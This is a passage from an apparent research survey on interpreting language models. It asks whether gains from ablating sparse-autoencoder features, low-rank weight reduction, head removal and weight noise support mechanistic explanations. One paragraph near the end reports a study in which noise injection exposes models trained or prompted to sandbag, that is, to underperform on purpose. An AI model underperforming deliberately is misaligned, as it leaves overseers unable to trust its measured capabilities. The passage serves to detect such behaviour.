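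That test would not decide between late second steps and weak early recall, because an activation from another question could also prompt recall of the other spouse, but timing on individual questions could distinguish them. If late second steps cause the failures, back-patching should work best where the model identified the bridge entity late, and only with source layers after that point. If weak recall causes them, success should depend on how faintly the final answer appeared in the early layers at the last token, whether or not the bridge entity was already there. A more direct test would remove the information about the bridge entity from the copied activation and leave any information about the answer. The patch should then fail if late second steps are the cause, but could still work if weak recall is.

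## Removing features judged irrelevant from a biased classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) decided what to change before they measured the result, whereas the back-patching researchers used the correct answers to decide which patches counted. They trained a classifier that relied on people's gender to guess their profession, read through the internal features it used, and removed those they judged irrelevant to profession. On a fairer set of biographies, its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. This is good evidence that the classifier had relied on those features and that they carried information about gender. It is much weaker evidence about how the classifier worked, because deleting words such as "she" from the biographies produces a similar gain.

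### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to know what removing it would take away. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active on any one input:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, each v is a feature's fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active on the current input, b is a constant, and ε is the part of x the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the f values, which drives most of them to zero. For the small language model Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 32,768 features for each activation of 512 numbers. In the residual stream, 54 to 108 features were active at once on average, depending on the layer, and ε accounted for 1–15% of the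 variance.

Nobody specifies which concepts the autoencoder should find, so people name each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. On a scale from 0 to 100, machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of features from the biography experiment at 81.5 on average, compared with 36.0 for neurons from the same task. To ablate a feature, researchers set its f to zero, which removes fv from the activation and leaves the rest, including ε, in place.

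### The biography experiment

The method is called SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. Marks and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with profession and gender. They drew an ambiguous set, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

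1. They averaged Pythia-70M's activations over each biography in the ambiguous set and trained a linear classifier on the averages to tell professors from nurses. The language model itself stayed fixed.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the 67 features whose effect passed a threshold.
3. They read passages of general text on which each feature was most active, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these was active on words about women and promoted "husband" and "née". A feature that they kept was active on "nurse" and "RN", short for registered nurse.
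4. They ablated the 55 features and measured accuracy on the balanced set.
5. In a further test, they retrained the linear classifier on the ambiguous set with the features still ablated.

They also ran the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, where they removed 43 of 46 features. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of the same answers that would be correct if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so a classifier that ignores gender should get about 50%. The worst group is the one of the four groups on which the classifier is least accurate.

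| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
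| Neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Similarity to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they could not run SHIFT on them. Instead, they used gender labels from the balanced set to pick the neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy. Even with this unfair advantage, ablating neurons helped much less than SHIFT in Pythia and did harm in Gemma, because those neurons also helped recognise professions.

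Using the same labels to choose features gave almost the same averages as human judgement in Pythia and somewhat better results in Gemma. The apparently much lower worst-group accuracy for the label-based choice in Pythia deserves little weight, because with four groups of equal size, the profession and gender figures in the same row imply that no group was below about 68%.

The keyword method measures how similar a biography is to words such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. It needs no autoencoder, and in Gemma it outperformed SHIFT until the researchers retrained the classifier.

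### Why this gain is stronger evidence than most

The two accuracies make it possible to work out which biographies the classifier gets right. Male professors and female nurses match the pattern in the training data, while female professors and male nurses break it. As the groups are equal in size,

accuracy on matching groups = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50%

accuracy on mismatched groups = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

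In Pythia, the original classifier was right about 99.3% of the time on matching groups and 24.5% on mismatched ones. After the ablation, its accuracy was 92.5% and 84.5%. Removing the features therefore made the classifier worse on the kind of biography it was trained on and far better on the kind missing from its training data. Anyone searching for ablations that improved accuracy on the ambiguous set would have rejected this one. The ablation is therefore very different from a pruning mask or a trained edit, which is optimised to raise the score.

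The researchers had also settled what the features meant before the test, using general text and no labels beyond those in the ambiguous set. They knew the answer in advance because they had built the gender bias into the data. But they judged each feature once and didn't try many sets of features on the balanced data to find the best.

The explanation predicted that profession accuracy would rise and gender accuracy would fall. These predictions largely overlap, because as long as the classifier stays near 100% on matching groups, the two accuracies must add up to about 150%, and any rise in one brings an equal fall in the other. Damage alone could also easily cause the fall in gender accuracy, since random guessing gets 50% on both measures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the rise in profession accuracy, which damage would not produce.

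A general shift towards one profession can't explain the rise either. The original classifier was wrong about three-quarters of the time on each of the mismatched groups, male nurses and female professors. A constant push towards "nurse" would improve its accuracy on male nurses but reduce it on female professors. After SHIFT, the classifier was right at least 76% of the time on all four groups.

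Retraining on the ambiguous set provides a further test, because gender still predicted every label there and the new classifier could have used it again if it were easily accessible. Its gender accuracy was only 52.0% in Pythia, and its profession accuracy equalled that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Some trace of gender may have survived, but it must have been harder to use than the information about profession.

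The random control is weaker than it looks. The autoencoders used for Pythia contain about half a million features in total. If the researchers drew 55 at random from all of these, the sample would almost never include any of the 67 that mattered, so removing it should have no effect. The unchanged scores suggest that they did draw from the full set, since removing 55 of the 67 would almost certainly have changed at least one score. A better control would remove 55 features chosen at random from the 67. On average, this would remove about 45 of the features judged irrelevant and 10 of the 12 judged relevant, so it would test whether choosing features by human judgement works better than removing most of them at random.

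### Gendered words as a simpler explanation

The essay *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the embedding, where the model has not yet processed any context, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Ablating only these ten raised profession accuracy to 85.6% and worst-group accuracy to 72.3%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had found similar results in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with 86% for the embedding alone and 88% for all locations.

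Ablating either group of features alone gives most of the gain from ablating both, so the two separate gains add up to far more than the combined gain. This is probably because the groups carry the same information at different stages. The words "she" and "his" enter at the embedding, and later layers pass on what they convey. The overall gain therefore doesn't measure how much any one feature matters.

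The essay also describes a version with no autoencoder. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier, which reached 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% for the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The comparison isn't quite even, because the new classifier used activations from layer 1, while Marks and colleagues used layer 4, where deleting words gave 86.5%. But using an earlier layer is a simple change, and in a different model even a classifier trained directly on the embeddings reached 92.7% after word deletion.

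These results support the claim that the classifier relied on gender, but undermine the claim that the gain required any insight into the model's internal processing. SHIFT can still reveal a bias nobody suspected, whereas a person must already know about the bias to delete the right words. It may also work for signals spread across a whole passage, but success on this task is little reason to expect that. If SHIFT succeeded here because it amounted to deleting words, it could fail wherever deleting words fails.

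The model might accumulate evidence from gendered words, or it might infer the gender of the person the biography describes. Ablating gender features would improve accuracy in both cases, but the two explanations predict different results on biographies that mention other people. Researchers could tell them apart using, for example, the biography of a male nurse who writes at length about his wife and daughters. The female words should push the classifier towards "nurse" if it only accumulates evidence from words, but should make little difference if it infers the nurse's own gender. Knowing that a feature encodes gender isn't enough to decide between these explanations without also knowing how the model computes the feature and how later layers use it.

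### Features that carry more than their labels

People who label a feature mostly see the texts that activate it most strongly. The feature may respond to something else at lower strengths, or its direction may overlap with another concept's. Suppose g is the direction for gender, p is a perpendicular direction for profession, and a feature has the direction v = 0.8g + 0.6p. Its strongest examples all contain female words, so people label it "gender". If the classifier gives gender a weight of 3 and profession a weight of 1, the feature contributes 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0 to the score for each unit of activity. Ablating it removes 2.4 from gender, as the label implies, but also 0.6 from profession.

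Something similar may have happened in Gemma. By the formula above, SHIFT cut accuracy on matching groups from 99.6% to 77.5%, which suggests that the classifier had used some of the removed features to recognise professions. Alternatively, the ablation may have moved all the activations relative to the classifier's threshold. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0%, so the remaining activations still held plenty of information about profession.

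Measuring only the bias would miss this kind of damage. *GKnow* (2026), which examines how far gender bias is entangled with factual knowledge about gender, found that ablating gender-related neurons also made personal pronouns less likely, while ablating random neurons had no significant effect. But in one case from *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), ablating features that link names to gender reduced profession bias by 6% and slightly improved the model's ability to predict gender from names. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that masking features for a protected attribute affects performance on other tasks, and proposes an adjustment to prevent this.

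### SHIFT as a benchmark

Researchers soon began to use the gain from SHIFT to compare autoencoders, on the reasoning that a better autoencoder should separate gender from profession more cleanly. Karvonen and colleagues automated the test and named it spurious correlation removal. Their score is

S = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the desired concept − accuracy before)

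On this scale, the original SHIFT result in Pythia would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

At first a language model replaced the human judge. It agreed only moderately with human labels, but this made little difference, because scores with and without its judgement had a correlation of 0.81. The widely used test suite *SAEBench* (2025) dropped the judge. It trains a separate classifier to predict gender and ablates the features that contribute most to that classifier. This saves money and avoids a judge's biases, but it removes one of the main strengths of the original experiment, because nobody has to say what a feature means before the test. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder can isolate a labelled signal, but not that anyone has understood its features.

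The automated test doesn't always remove gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession, which left little room to improve, so they reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve gender accuracy. For professors and nurses, the best autoencoder raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the rule as ablating whichever signal the classifier initially predicts more accurately. The gain in this version shows that the two signals are separable, but not whether either is relevant to the task.

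*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the test to compare ways of combining several autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returned to the original biography task but used a sparse linear classifier to choose features. This method's profession accuracy was similar to SHIFT's and sometimes slightly better, and its gender accuracy was close to 50%. Two procedures for finding a circuit can therefore produce about the same gain, in which case the gain is no reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

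Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers should stop using spurious correlation removal to evaluate autoencoders. When the test ablated 500 features, scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which would mean that training makes them worse. With ten features, scores still fell for two of the four autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues had seen scores rise on average during training, but they used different settings and trained for 200 million tokens, compared with 1.5 billion in the main part of Chanin's audit.

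Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. When the test ablated many features, autoencoders that had recovered the true features more accurately tended to score lower. A gain from ablating features can therefore be larger when the features are less accurate, so its size can't be used to measure how faithful they are. This result doesn't overturn the original experiment, in which people had to recognise what each feature meant.

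### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether features that people can understand are also better for controlling a model. They studied 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering by using each feature's direction as a steering vector and having a language model rate the resulting text on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

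They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of autoencoders, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, when only about 50 features were active at a time. It was slightly negative in the two groups with the most active features, though neither result was statistically significant.

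To find features that steer well, the team then amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words changed, and favoured the features with the largest changes in either direction. The average steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B. After this selection, τ was −0.069 (interval −0.202 to 0.067). The team concluded that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the most effective features.

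That conclusion goes further than the data support. The first correlation compared interpretability with the steering score, and the second compared it with the percentage gain from selection. Suppose selection raises a more interpretable autoencoder from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The first steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 150%, so this pair would count against interpretability in the second correlation. The interpretability score also described the whole autoencoder rather than the features that survived selection.

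The weak correlation before selection is the more useful result. As with trained edits at random attention heads, successful steering is a poor guide to whether people understand what a direction represents in the unmodified model. Testing whether selection changes this would require scoring the selected features for interpretability and comparing those scores with how well the features steer.

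## Gains from cutting weights or adding noise

Marks and colleagues judged what each feature meant before they removed it. Other researchers have improved models by deleting weights, removing attention heads or adding random noise without first identifying a mechanism. Their results help estimate how often a change improves performance when no explanation guides it. That rate is the best available guide to how likely a gain would be if an explanation were wrong, so it limits how strongly any gain can support an explanation.

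### Low-rank approximation of weight matrices

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced single weight matrices in trained language models with simpler approximations. They call the method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction v, multiplies the result by its singular value σ, and adds that much of a direction u to the output. LASER keeps the k parts with the largest σ and deletes the rest.

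Suppose a matrix turns two inputs, x and y, into scores for two answers:

"Spain" = 4x − 0.6y

"the" = 3x + 0.8y

Its singular values are 5 and 1. The first part supplies the terms in x and the second supplies the terms in y. If x and y are both 1, the full matrix gives "Spain" 3.4 and "the" 3.8, so "the" scores higher. Deleting the second part changes the scores to 4 and 3, so "Spain" scores higher. The deletion corrects a mistake if the right answer is "Spain", but creates a new one if the sentence continued with "the".

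Sharma and colleagues searched over both MLP matrices in every layer and several values of k, about 400 settings for GPT-J. They used 20% of each dataset to choose the most accurate setting and measured its accuracy on the other 80%. The matrices in GPT-J have up to 4,096 parts, and the best setting often kept only 1% of them. The first three tasks in the table have open-ended answers, and the rest have a fixed set of labels. Roberta is a model that fills in missing words.

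| Task | Roberta | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (CounterFact) | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Questions that combine facts (HotPotQA) | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| Facts from Wikidata | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| True or false claims (FEVER) | 50.0% → 52.3% | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| Gender from a biography | 87.5% → 93.7% | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
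| Profession from a biography | 64.5% → 72.5% | 75.6% → 82.1% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| True or false answers (TruthfulQA) | 56.2% → 56.2% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 37.1% → 41.8% | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases, and by more than 10 points in five of them. The researchers measured accuracy on data they hadn't used to choose the settings, so a lucky choice can't explain the larger gains. The smallest gains, such as GPT-J's 0.7 points on TruthfulQA, could be sampling error.

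In GPT-J, cutting the attention matrices helped little on CounterFact. Cutting the MLP matrices hurt performance in the early layers and began to help around layer 20 of 28. In Llama 2, the best setting for every task was in the last quarter of the network. In Roberta, however, five of the eight best settings were in the first four of its 12 layers.

### Conflicting answers or a missing competitor

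Sharma and colleagues suggest that the small parts of a matrix often hold answers that conflict with the one in the large parts, and that this conflict makes the model produce a generic word. On CounterFact questions that GPT-J got right only after LASER, the original model had often answered with a word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers did the opposite of LASER and kept only the small parts, GPT-J gave either a generic word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. The gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data.

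This evidence fits the explanation but is only a weak test of it. The matrix feeds a nonlinear function, so what the small parts produce alone may differ from what they contribute to the full matrix. The result for rare facts would probably appear under most explanations, because a model already gets more of the common facts right and has less room to improve on them.

The researchers also describe LASER as denoising, and *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later version the same way. But deleting the small parts made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, which should not happen if those parts held only noise. The model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. The small parts therefore do something useful, and calling them noise makes sense only relative to the question-answering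 test.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give a more specific account, arguing that MLP layers tend to learn which words commonly follow the last one, while attention finds answers in the context. LASER changed Pythia-1B's output for the prompt "Madrid is located in" as follows.

| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
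| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 |

The probability of "Spain" rose partly because "the" and "a" fell. If LASER had only lowered those two words, and the other words had shared the freed probability in proportion, "Spain" would have reached about 0.18. That is less than 0.300 but enough to make it the top answer. "The" was also a sensible prediction, since "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is a normal sentence. As with the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, the test score improves when the intervention removes a prediction that is often correct elsewhere.

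Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small transformer trained on a task they designed. After a trigger token, the next token was an answer available from the context half the time and a fixed generic token the other half. The trained model correctly gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5. Removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the context's answer to about 0.98. The original model was better at the task it had learned, but the removal would look like a large improvement on a test where the generic token is never the right answer.

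Sharma and colleagues don't report a control that deletes random parts of a matrix. A matched control would delete random parts with the same combined size as the parts LASER removed, in the same layer. The researchers did try two other deletions in GPT-J. Removing a whole layer could beat leaving its matrix intact, but did worse than LASER. This suggests that the large parts help with the test and the small parts hurt, as they propose. Setting the smallest individual weights in a late MLP matrix to zero gave a gain similar to LASER's, so the benefit doesn't depend on splitting the matrix by singular values.

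### Gains from a shifted balance between labels

Shifting a model's balance between two labels can raise its accuracy, although a general change in its confidence leaves accuracy the same. On the gender task, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% while its loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 2.1% to 1.5%. Accuracy could still rise because the test only compares "male" with "female". GPT-J may already have been able to separate the two groups of biographies while giving one of the words too much probability.

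Some scores in the table look like those of a model that gives one answer to every question. Roberta and GPT-J both began at exactly 37.1% on the task about whether one sentence implies another. If both models always gave the same label, always giving the other label would score 62.9%, close to the 63.4% Llama 2 reached after LASER. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 rose to 56.2%, exactly Roberta's score both before and after LASER. These matches don't prove that the models gave constant answers, but published counts of each label would show whether they did.

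A simple control would correct the balance directly. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, did this for image classifiers by adding a fixed number to the score of each class c:

correction = log(true share of c) − log(predicted share of c)

If half the biographies describe women but a model answers "female" only 20% of the time, the correction adds log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, to the score for "female". On a two-class task with birds on unusual backgrounds, this kind of correction raised accuracy on the worst group by 5.0 points, matching the gain from a search over random changes to the scores. Applying it to GPT-J with the same labelled data that LASER used for its search would show how much of LASER's gain on the gender task requires changing the weights.

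*Compress to Impress* (2025) describes a faster version of LASER that uses 100 examples. For the three open-ended tasks, its search found the same best location as the original, the MLP input matrix in GPT-J's last layer. But the best layer moved from 24 to 6 for judging whether claims are true or false, and from 26 to 7 for judging whether one sentence implies another. The faster version also approximates the matrices somewhat differently, which could explain the changes. Still, a location that moves this much is weak evidence that the original search found where the model does the task.

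### Removing one attention head at a time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of an English–French translation model that reads the English sentence. They measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. The full model scored 36.05.

Removing a head changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) in only eight of 96 tests. Four of these removals improved the score, by 0.15 to 0.24 points. If no head mattered, chance would produce about one significant change, so most of the eight are probably real. The effects of removing heads also had a correlation above 0.5 with the effects on a second set of texts.

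Counting every improvement, however small, gives a very different rate, with 71 of the 96 removals helping. These gains are not independent evidence, because all the comparisons share one baseline. If the full model happened to do slightly badly on the test sentences, many altered versions would appear slightly better.

The same problem occurs with more recent models when researchers report the best head. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four models and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. Removing one head in the first layer cut accuracy to almost zero in several models, but removing others often preserved or improved it. In one model, removing one head raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. They take such gains as a sign that some heads contribute redundant or harmful information.

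Chance could produce large gains of this kind. Suppose a subject has 70 problems, and removing any one head changes whether the model answers correctly on 14 of them, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The average effect is zero, but the best of 12 such heads will gain about six problems on average, or 9 percentage points. Testing the chosen head on fresh problems, as Dahiya and Blondin did with fresh prompts, would show whether it really harms performance.

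### Random noise in the weights

*Neural Thickets* provides the most direct estimate of how often an unguided change helps. The study added random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models and compared 500 altered versions of each model with the original. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, almost none of the altered versions matched or beat the original on school mathematics, and 8% did so on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. For the largest, with 32 billion weights, 64% did so on school mathematics and 60% on Countdown.

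Some of the improvement came from formatting rather than better reasoning. *Neural Thickets* combined the 50 best versions of a 3-billion-weight model by majority vote. This made 19.0% of the school mathematics problems correct by putting the answer in the required format, and another 12.3% correct by replacing a wrong answer with the right one. The formatting gains would give no real support to an explanation of how a model does arithmetic.

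Dufour and colleagues repeated the work and showed that such combined gains don't require any change inside the network. They added a fixed random number to each token's logit, kept the 50 best of 1,000 versions, and combined their answers by voting. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. Voting over randomly sampled answers from the unmodified model gave 77.7%, so most of the benefit came from voting.

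The gain from any single altered model was much smaller. On Countdown, the best one improved by 11 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 2.4 on new ones. On the new questions, the selected models averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen altered models 69.4% and the original 67.7%. Adding random noise without selecting the best models therefore accounted for about 85% of the selected models' average gain.

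### How often unguided changes help

The rate depends heavily on the model and on what counts as a gain.

| Unguided change | What counts as a gain | Share that gained |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one translation head | Any rise in BLEU | 74% |
| Remove one translation head | Significant rise in BLEU | 4% |
| Noise in all weights, 0.5 billion weights | Matching or beating the original | 0–8% |
| Noise in all weights, 32 billion weights | Matching or beating the original | 60–64% |
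| Noise in one matrix, 7 billion weights | Any rise on the 200 Countdown questions used for selection | 92–98% |
| LASER after a full search | Any rise in accuracy on separate questions | 92% |

If 64% of unguided changes produce a gain, then a gain can raise the probability that an explanation is right from 50% to at most 61%. If only 4% do, a gain can raise it to at most 96%. But the 4% rate applies only to a researcher who names one head in advance and then finds a significant improvement. Someone who tries all 96 heads and explains the best one afterwards should expect to find a gain.

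Sharma and colleagues searched without an explanation to guide them, yet they improved accuracy on new questions in 22 of 24 cases (last row). If they had first proposed a mechanism for each task and then searched just as widely, success would have been weak evidence for the mechanism. A gain of more than 10 points would be stronger evidence, since only five of the 24 searches produced one.

These rates may include some changes that accidentally hit a real source of interference. They may also be too low for false explanations that start from a component chosen because it tracks the right answer, like neuron N in the film-review example.

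The rates also don't apply to models that have little room to improve. *Neural Thickets* trained a small network only on straight lines, and the network continued new lines so well that random changes could not help. The modular addition network and GPT-2 small on the naming task have little room either, so researchers would need to measure how often unguided changes improve the loss or the logit difference instead. Gains in overall language modelling are a separate case too, since LASER improved question answering while making GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text.

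Some models, at the other extreme, score below their ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, compared ordinary models with models made to underperform by prompts, training or incentives. They added random noise to the weights at many strengths and divided the best resulting score by the original score. The ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and 1.18 to 10.3 for the underperforming ones.

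The largest ratios partly reflect very low starting points. A tenfold rise is possible only from a score below 10%. A model that guesses among four options gets 25%, so noise that made the model guess would more than double its score. But guessing can't explain every case. In one test, two noisy versions of a large model solved all 30 school mathematics problems, while the original solved 20. The noise held no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. In a model like this, a gain from disabling a component would be weak evidence that the component caused the low score, unless noise of the same size elsewhere failed to help.

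## How the cases compare and which tests separate the causes

The table below compares the cases. The naming task has two rows because researchers ran its most informative controls on different models.

| Explanation | Intervention | Gain | Strongest rival cause | Control and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small network adds by rotation at five frequencies | Delete all other frequencies | Loss down 70% | Noise removal | Deleting the five frequencies instead made the network worse than guessing |
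| Two heads in GPT-2 small work against the right name | Remove both heads | Logit difference up 2.3 | The heads only react to other heads | With the name movers already gone, four-fifths of the gain disappeared |
| Copying heads push a half-trained model towards the wrong name | Replace their outputs with averages | Logit difference up 0.2–0.8 | Any disruption of these heads would help | When researchers changed the name the heads read, the heads promoted the new name |
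| About ten nodes match pronouns to names | Ablate every other node | Low loss from very few nodes | The search for a mask creates the performance | The same search found about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task |
| A few dozen heads encode truthfulness | Add fixed vectors to their outputs | Alpaca's main score up from 32.5% to 65.1% | A good enough edit works in many places | Trained edits at random heads often did as well |
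| The second step of a two-step question starts too late | Copy a late activation into an earlier layer | 32–66% of failures corrected | Selection from several hundred tries | No test with layers fixed in advance, though successes clustered at certain layers |
| A classifier relies on features for gender | Ablate 55 features | Accuracy up from 61.9% to 88.5% | The ablation amounts to deleting gendered words | Ablating random features did nothing, but deleting the words helped about as much |
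| Small parts of weight matrices hold conflicting answers | Delete those parts | Accuracy up in 22 of 24 cases | Removal of a competitor that is often right elsewhere | In GPT-J, deleting the smallest single weights helped about as much, and LASER slightly worsened predictions of ordinary text |

The cases differ in what the researchers had predicted before they measured the gain. Marks and colleagues had named their gender features and committed to removing them before they tested the classifier on the fairer biographies. Nanda and colleagues also had their explanation first, but it predicted only that deleting the other frequencies would do no harm. It gave no reason to expect the drop of about 80% in loss when they replaced the network's logits with their five-cosine formula. Biran and colleagues predicted that some patch would help but used the right answers to find out which one did.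 Sharma and colleagues searched for gains and proposed an explanation afterwards, so those gains can't also serve as a test of it.

Choosing which part of a network to delete can bring in information about the answer, even though the deletion itself does not. A choice among N options passes on at most log₂N bits. For LASER on GPT-J, Sharma and colleagues chose among about 400 settings once per task, so the choice carried at most 9 bits for a whole dataset. For back-patching, Biran and colleagues chose among at least 496 pairs of layers for every question, which allows about 9 bits per question, enough to single out one answer from nearly 500 candidates. Most choices carry much less information than these upper limits, but the difference between the limits explains why selection is a minor concern for LASER's large gains and a serious one for back-patching.

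Some of the claims are about location, such as which heads are said to encode truthfulness, and others are about an algorithm, such as adding by rotation or answering in two steps. Comparing the chosen components with random ones helps test claims about location, but it helps much less with claims about algorithms, because rival algorithms can use the same components. The Clock and the Pizza, for example, need the same frequencies. The claim about gender features falls between the two, since it is about what the features represent but not how the model computes them.

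### Tests for gains that many changes would produce

Researchers should first measure the gain on data they did not use to choose the component, layer or strength, because every later comparison depends on that figure. Fresh data corrects for luck in the choice, but it doesn't explain why the change works. LASER's large gains held up on new questions even though no mechanism had guided the search. The fresh data should also differ from the original data in ways that could affect the result. Dahiya and Blondin changed the sentence templates as well as the names, since heads chosen on one template may work only on that template.

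A matched random control estimates how often the gain would appear if the choice of component made no difference. With B random sets of components, the usual estimate is

p = (1 + number of random sets that gain at least as much) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 random sets match the gain, p is 0.04. With only 20 random sets, p can't fall below 0.048, even if none of them matches it. The random sets should be as close as possible to the chosen one in layer, size of the change and tuning effort. The heads in the truthfulness study easily beat random heads under the original method, but Wang and Veitch suspected that the random heads had received poorly estimated vectors. Even if the comparison is fair, the chosen components may help for a reason the explanation doesn't mention.

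Researchers can also keep the place and size of the intervention but replace its content with noise. If noise helps as much as the original intervention, the gain came from what the intervention destroyed. Noise helped nearly as much at the second mention of the name in the half-trained Pythia model. If noise doesn't help, the content matters, though it may be different from what the explanation claims. One draw of noise can do unusual damage, so the test needs many draws.

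In the most demanding comparison for a claim about location, researchers train edits at the proposed location and at others, then compare the best edit from each. As in the truthfulness case, this can show that the proposed location isn't special, but not whether the unmodified model uses it.

### Tests of what a component does

The remaining tests require the explanation to make more specific predictions. If strengthening a component helps because the model uses it, weakening it should hurt. If removing a component helps because it interferes, strengthening it should hurt. Harm from the opposite intervention is good evidence that the unmodified network depends on the component, whereas a gain can come from changing the output through a component the network doesn't normally rely on. Researchers should compare this harm with the harm from intervening on similar components, since many components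 lower the score when damaged. A lack of harm is also hard to interpret. Removing the name movers in GPT-2 small barely changed the score because other heads compensated.

In a content swap, researchers replace the information a component carries with specific other information and check whether the output changes to match. Noise removal, general damage and a push towards one answer can't easily produce the particular answer that matches the replacement, so this test is the best of the eight at showing what a component carries. It doesn't show how the network computed that information or what later layers do with it. An oversized or unnatural replacement can also cause an effect that would never occur in ordinary use, so Shih and colleagues compared the size of their edits with natural differences.

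Averages can hide whether an intervention affects the right items. An explanation of why the network fails should predict which answers the intervention will change. Zhong and colleagues, for example, could predict which pairs of numbers a Pizza network with one circle would get wrong. If two explanations predict changes in the same items, this test can't separate them, so the most useful items are those on which their predictions differ.

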